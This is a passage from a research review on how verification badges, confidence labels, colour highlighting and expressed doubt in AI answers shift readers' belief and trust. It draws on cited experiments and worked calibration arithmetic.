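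Labels also made people less likely to believe claims shown with AI-generated pictures, whether the claims were true or false. Overall, labels made people slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones. Their d′, a signal-detection measure of discernment, was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them, a barely significant difference.

This inference was a mistake, unlike the one in Pennycook and colleagues' second experiment. The label described how the picture was made, and the researchers had balanced the posts so that a picture's origin did not indicate whether the claim was true. Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the platform labels all false content. They also suggest that the labels may have drawn attention to AI and away from older tricks, such as a real photograph with a misleading caption. A badge that means "this sentence matches a source" could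 cause similar confusion if readers take it to mean "this sentence is true".

Researchers also use "spillover" for effects other than changes in belief about unmarked claims. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) showed 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income. An AI label made the article seem less accurate and reduced interest in the policy, but it didn't change support for the policy or concern about misinformation. Since participants read only one article, the experiment didn't test whether the label affected belief in unmarked claims.

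### From headlines to sentences in one answer

Headlines are a poor proxy for the claims in an AI answer because they come from different publishers and concern different events, so learning that one is false reveals little about the next. The sentences in an answer come from one model responding to one question, so a mark on some of them is evidence about the others. Readers are therefore more likely to extend trust from marked claims to unmarked ones in an answer than in a list of headlines, and they often have better reason to.

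It can also do more harm there, because the claims that software verifies aren't a random sample. Names and dates are easier to match against a web page than advice and predictions. In an answer about a medicine, the manufacturer and the year of approval might have badges while the recommended dose has none. Those badges would be poor evidence about the dose, which is the claim most likely to hurt someone if it's wrong.

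People in the headline experiments also had to judge every item separately, whereas someone reading an AI answer usually wants to know what to do and may accept or reject all of it. Such a reader might doubt an unmarked sentence if asked about it but otherwise never notice that it has no badge. And the headline experiments mostly used warnings, while the marks in AI answers are mostly signs of approval.

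A mark may have more effect when only some items carry it than when all of them do. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people read human-written Airbnb profiles. Attributing a profile to AI lowered trust in it only when people believed they were looking at a mixture of AI-written and human-written profiles.

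AI answers that mark only some of their claims are already common. For example, the Google health overviews that Agnoli and colleagues audited left many factual statements without a citation. Yet no published experiment appears to have tested whether badges or citations on some claims in an AI answer change belief in the rest. Zhang and colleagues' panels covered whole texts and showed either full verification or none, so no participant saw a partial result such as "3/5 claims verified".

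A few experiments come close to testing this. In *HoT*, highlights marked facts that the model had carried over from the question. An answer could therefore be wrong because of an unhighlighted reasoning step, even if every highlighted fact was accurate. Readers were more likely to accept wrong answers with highlights than without them, which is consistent with a halo effect. But they judged only the final answer, so it isn't clear whether they believed the unhighlighted steps or just stopped checking.

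*Facilitating Human-LLM Collaboration through Factuality Scores and Source Attributions* (2024) reports a test in which colours showed how factual each phrase of an answer was. The researchers wrote both the answer and the scores by hand. People trusted the model more when every phrase had a colour than when none did. Some who had at first thought the model inaccurate trusted it more after seeing that the colours had correctly flagged its errors, so they were crediting the model with the checker's work. Similarly, Irons and colleagues found that a second AI's explanations raised people's ratings of the first.

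Doubt about one claim may also spread to the others. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer reduced overreliance but also made people reject more correct answers. If people discard a whole answer because of one uncertain phrase, they also lose its correct claims.

A direct test would use answers with several claims that the researchers know to be true or false, and would randomly vary which claims carry badges. One group would see no badges, another would see badges on some of the true claims, and a third would also see "not checked" beside each claim that the program hadn't examined. Participants would estimate the probability that each claim is true. The third group matters most for designers, because Pennycook and colleagues' "TRUE" stamps worked by making clear what a missing mark meant. A "not checked" label might do the same for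 badges, but it would also show how much of the answer nobody had verified, and companies may be reluctant to show that.

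## What confidence labels do to belief

A confidence indicator, unlike a badge, can easily appear on every answer. It can calibrate trust only if it usually shows higher confidence for right answers than for wrong ones, and if readers adjust their belief to match. The best recent models give fairly sensible confidence ratings when researchers ask for them, but readers use these ratings surprisingly little.

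### Whether stated confidence tracks accuracy

A model is calibrated if 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions and states its confidence in each answer:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right answers | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50 | 48 | 96% | −6 points |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | +10 points |
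| 50% | 20 | 6 | 30% | +20 points |

The assistant states 76% confidence on average and is right 72% of the time, so it is overconfident by four points. That average hides larger errors in both directions. Expected calibration error, the usual measure, ignores the direction of each gap and weights its size by the number of answers:

0.5 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 10 points

An assistant that stated 72% for every answer would have no calibration error, but its readers could not tell which answers to doubt. The Brier score penalises this. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence as a fraction and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The assistant in the table scores 0.146, and one that always stated 72% would score 0.202.

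*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025. The models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were too confident on hard questions and not confident enough on easy ones. In one test, they guessed the age at which a person would die, given the person's sex and current age. They put the chance that their guess was within one year at 34.2%, when it was 9.6%, and the chance that it was within 20 years at 80.5%, when it was 92.0%.

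People make the same mistake, which is a problem for confidence labels because the overconfidence is greatest where readers most need a warning. But on the lifespan test, models that reason before answering had a calibration error of only 3.7 points, compared with 15.0 for the other models.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, tested 15 models, most of them newer, on 200 four-choice questions. Some were unanswerable without inside knowledge, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Someone who guesses at random and always states 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both scored 0.103, but five models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, even though it was one of the newest.

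ffrench-Constant and colleagues conclude that the most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was not the best calibrated. That is a thin basis for separating the two qualities, since its score equals Claude's to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% for everything. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question was right only 70.5% of the time but scored 0.105, about half of the 0.208 that a constant 70.5% would earn. One volunteer can't stand for people in general, but this one seems to have known better than Gemini which answers to doubt. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released stronger models since.

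A model's stated confidence may not be the best basis for a label. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models' internal activity contains well-calibrated information about their accuracy, but their stated confidence is almost unrelated to it. Calibration error fell when the researchers steered the stated confidence to match the internal signal. Stated confidence is especially unreliable in small models. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong.

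### What models know and what people think they know

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people can infer a model's internal confidence from its prose alone. The 122 participants read the answers and usual explanations that GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or a small version of GPT-4o gave to questions on which the model's confidence varied. They then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

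In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time. The participants' estimates were higher for the right answer only 59% to 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also overestimated the models' accuracy.

In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations of different lengths that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Their confidence in the answers rose with both the stated certainty and the length of the explanation, but longer explanations did not make them better at spotting wrong answers. An assistant that writes at length about something it barely knows will therefore tend to inflate trust, even if it never claims to be certain.

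Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings for which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people's estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. When participants rejected the model's answer, their own was right 33% of the time and the model's was right 39% of the time. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know enough to replace it with a better one. A confidence label may be more useful to someone who can look the question up or ask an expert.

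These models are long out of date, and no participant saw the matched wording throughout. The comparison still shows why a company can't assume that a well-calibrated model will make its readers well calibrated.

### What "85% confident" means to readers

In March 2025, Warren and colleagues interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. All wanted to know how confident a chatbot was, but they disagreed about what a figure such as "85% confident" would mean. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or as how closely the answer followed its source. One thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, and said, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Several switched between meanings during the interview.

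An 85% confidence label, read as a probability, means that about one answer in seven is wrong, so important answers are worth checking. But a reader who takes the label to mean "already verified" has no reason to check, and treats it like a verified-claim badge even though nobody has verified the answer.

Most of the eight preferred percentages to words because numbers seemed more exact, but that impression may be misleading. In Michael and colleagues' lifespan test, 91% of the figures from models without reasoning were multiples of five, much like the rough numbers people give.

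Warren and colleagues surveyed 1,000 regular AI users in the United States two months later. Most (94.7%) said they verified some answers but not all, while 3.9% said they never verified any and 1.4% said they always did. Those who verified answers mostly looked things up online or reviewed the chatbot's sources. Asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was among the least common methods. Yet 79% thought it important to know when a chatbot was unsure about health questions, compared with 59% for everyday information and 42% for role-play and games.

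These are self-reports, and browsing records suggest that people check much less than they say. The respondents may also have overrated their ability to judge answers. About 95% were at least somewhat confident they could judge a chatbot's accuracy, but participants in Warren and colleagues' later experiment rated right answers barely higher than wrong ones.

### High and low labels on the same answers

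In that experiment, about 4,100 of the 5,151 participants saw a sign of confidence with the chatbot's answer. The sign was a short label, a more prominent bubble, a percentage (85% or 30%), or a sentence such as "Plant experts agree" with source icons. Warren and colleagues assigned high and low confidence at random, so a sign of high confidence was as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one.

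People rated answers labeled high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy and answers labeled low-confidence at 3.62. The difference was about the same for right and wrong answers, as one would expect when the label carries no information and readers can't judge the answer for themselves. This comparison of high and low labels doesn't show how much a high label raises belief compared with no label.

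The difference was strikingly small. Converted from the five-point scale to a scale of 0% to 100%, the ratings were about 69% and 66%. A reader who took the percentages at face value would have moved by 55 points, from 30% to 85%, but these readers moved by about four. The conversion is crude, and only some participants saw percentages, but the effect didn't differ detectably between formats. When labels change belief this little, even a perfectly calibrated model would do little to help people tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

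Format also mattered little. Short labels earned slightly more trust than percentages, even though most interviewees had preferred percentages. Warren and colleagues found no detectable difference between topics in their analysis of accuracy ratings, although they suggest that confidence indicators worked less well for medical questions.

Learning whether the answer was right changed trust far more than any label had. On average, trust rose by 0.45 points when the answer was right and fell by 1.42 when it was wrong. Trust fell further after a wrong answer if the chatbot had seemed confident. One interviewee predicted this reaction to a confident error: "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again."

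Warren and colleagues argue that a confident error does extra damage because it breaks an expectation the label created. That is plausible, but a simpler explanation may account for part of the larger drop in people's opinion of the chatbot. High confidence had raised their opinion before the error, so it had further to fall to reach the same low point.

The participants had only a screenshot and no decision to make, which may partly explain why the labels had a weak effect. People with decisions to make appear to notice an AI's stated certainty, though it isn't clear that they act on it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) seems to describe the same fact-checking experiment as Warren, Shklovski and colleagues' study of evidence boxes. Participants' confidence in their own decisions averaged about 5.88 out of 7 when the AI's stated certainty was high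 and 5.63 when it was low. Their confidence differed by only about 0.14 points between right and wrong advice, so it followed the AI's certainty more closely than it followed whether the advice was right. But in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), which studied people answering questions with AI help, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether they switched answers, and its influence depended on the quality of the AI's explanations.

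### Colours for supported and doubtful text

In one arm of Li and Aral's experiment on AI search, 817 participants saw answers with green highlighting on statements that had valid references and orange on claims for which the researchers had found conflicting evidence online. Some questions showed both colours, and others only orange. The explanation of the colours was copied from Gemini's old double-check button, so the highlights are something between a confidence indicator and a verified-claim badge.

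Highlighting lowered trust by 0.157 points on the seven-point scale compared with the same text in plain form. Within the highlighted group, trust was 0.338 points lower when people saw only orange than when they saw both colours. Li and Aral write that both versions lowered trust, but their own figures cast doubt on this. The 0.157 is an average over the two versions. If people saw each version about equally often, the separate effects were roughly

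both colours: −0.157 + 0.338/2 = +0.01

orange only: −0.157 − 0.338/2 = −0.33

Almost all of the fall would then come from the orange-only version, which produced one of the largest drops in overall trust in the experiment. Showing green and orange together seems to have left overall trust about the same.

It may be sensible to rate an answer lower when it contains doubtful claims. But people rated each answer as a whole, so we can't tell whether they doubted only the orange sentences or the entire text. The colours also didn't make people read more carefully. They spent about five seconds less on each highlighted answer than on a plain one, and even less when the only colour was orange. The answers had no links, so readers had to leave the page to investigate a doubtful sentence.

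### "I'm not sure, but..."

An assistant can also express doubt in its own words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, tested this in September 2023 with 404 people, who answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they liked. Most also saw answers from a fictional AI system, half of which were wrong. For some participants, half the answers opened with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems...". Others saw an impersonal version, such as "It's not clear, but it seems...".

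| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI without expressions of doubt | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| AI with "I'm not sure, but..." | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| AI with "It's not clear, but..." | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4%* | 74.2% |

*How often people reached the AI's answer without seeing it.

The first-person phrase significantly reduced agreement and raised accuracy. The impersonal phrase changed both in the same directions, but its effects could be due to chance. People who saw no AI answers did best, which is unsurprising given that the AI was right only half the time.

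The phrases may have worked partly by prompting people to look for answers themselves. In the first-person group, people reported doing their own internet search for 34.1% of the answers that expressed doubt and 23.0% of the others. Asked why the system had expressed doubt, more than half of the people who saw either phrase said it couldn't answer the question, for instance because it found conflicting information. A few gave less helpful explanations, such as that it wanted to avoid liability or seem more human.

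Kim, Liao and colleagues attached expressions of doubt at random, so wrong answers were no more likely to carry them than right ones. Participants' accuracy still rose because the AI was wrong so often that almost any reason to check other sources helped. The result is therefore a poor guide to what would happen with assistants that are usually right.

Later work has been less encouraging about showing doubt as a remedy. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a 400-person experiment that tested a standing disclaimer, highlights on uncertain words, and advice that only implied its answer. These generally didn't help people rely on the AI more appropriately. In some conditions, people became more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have, or after ignoring it when they should have listened.

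### Whether lower trust is safer

Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious labels may be preferable because people see following wrong advice as worse than ignoring right advice. Their interviewees found low confidence in a right answer confusing but acceptable. Confirming a correct answer may take a doubtful reader only two minutes, while believing a wrong drug dose may seriously hurt them.

The figures from Kim, Liao and colleagues make it possible to put a price on caution, because they also compared doubtful and plain answers separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. With "I'm not sure, but...", people's accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.2% when the AI was right and rose from 43.6% to 52.0% when it was wrong. With "It's not clear, but...", it fell from 94.8% to 83.1% and rose from 32.8% to 48.0%. If an assistant attaches the phrase without regard to accuracy,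 it does more harm than good once

share of answers that are right > gain on wrong answers ÷ (gain on wrong answers + loss on right answers)

| Phrase | Loss when the AI is right | Gain when the AI is wrong | Does net harm if the AI is right more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 3.0 points | 8.4 points | 74% of the time |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 11.7 points | 15.2 points | 57% of the time |

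If an assistant is right 90% of the time, about as often as Google's overviews in Oumi's test, putting "It's not clear, but..." on 100 answers would make people lose about 10.5 right answers and avoid 1.5 wrong ones. With the first-person phrase, they would lose 2.7 and avoid 0.8. These estimates come from an exploratory analysis with fewer than 100 people per group, so the exact thresholds are uncertain. But as an assistant becomes more accurate, blanket caution will almost inevitably discourage people from using more right answers for each wrong one.

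At 90% accuracy, the impersonal phrase would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did at least seven times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is unlikely when the question is whether chest pain needs an ambulance, because a reader who rejects a right answer and stays at home can be hurt just as badly as one who accepts a wrong answer. In general, a system can't predict which mistake would harm its reader more.

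Expressions of doubt do less harm if the system uses them selectively. At 90% accuracy, "I'm not sure, but..." increases the number of right decisions only if it is more than about 3.2 times as likely to appear on a wrong answer as on a right one. The internal confidence scores of the small GPT-4o model in Steyvers and colleagues' study probably separated right from wrong answers well enough to meet this threshold. If the scores follow bell curves, the phrase could appear on about 42% of wrong answers and only 10% of right ones, a ratio of 4.2. If it appeared on about 20% of right answers, the ratio would fall to about 3.0 and the phrase would again reduce the number of right decisions.

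Even the selective version would produce only about one extra right decision per thousand answers, because so few people changed their minds. In Kim, Liao and colleagues' study, people who saw a wrong AI answer worded as uncertain still answered correctly only 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who had not seen the AI's answer. Readers might respond more strongly to an assistant that expressed uncertainty rarely and usually with good reason. To test this, researchers would have to let people use such an assistant long enough to learn that its warnings are usually justified.
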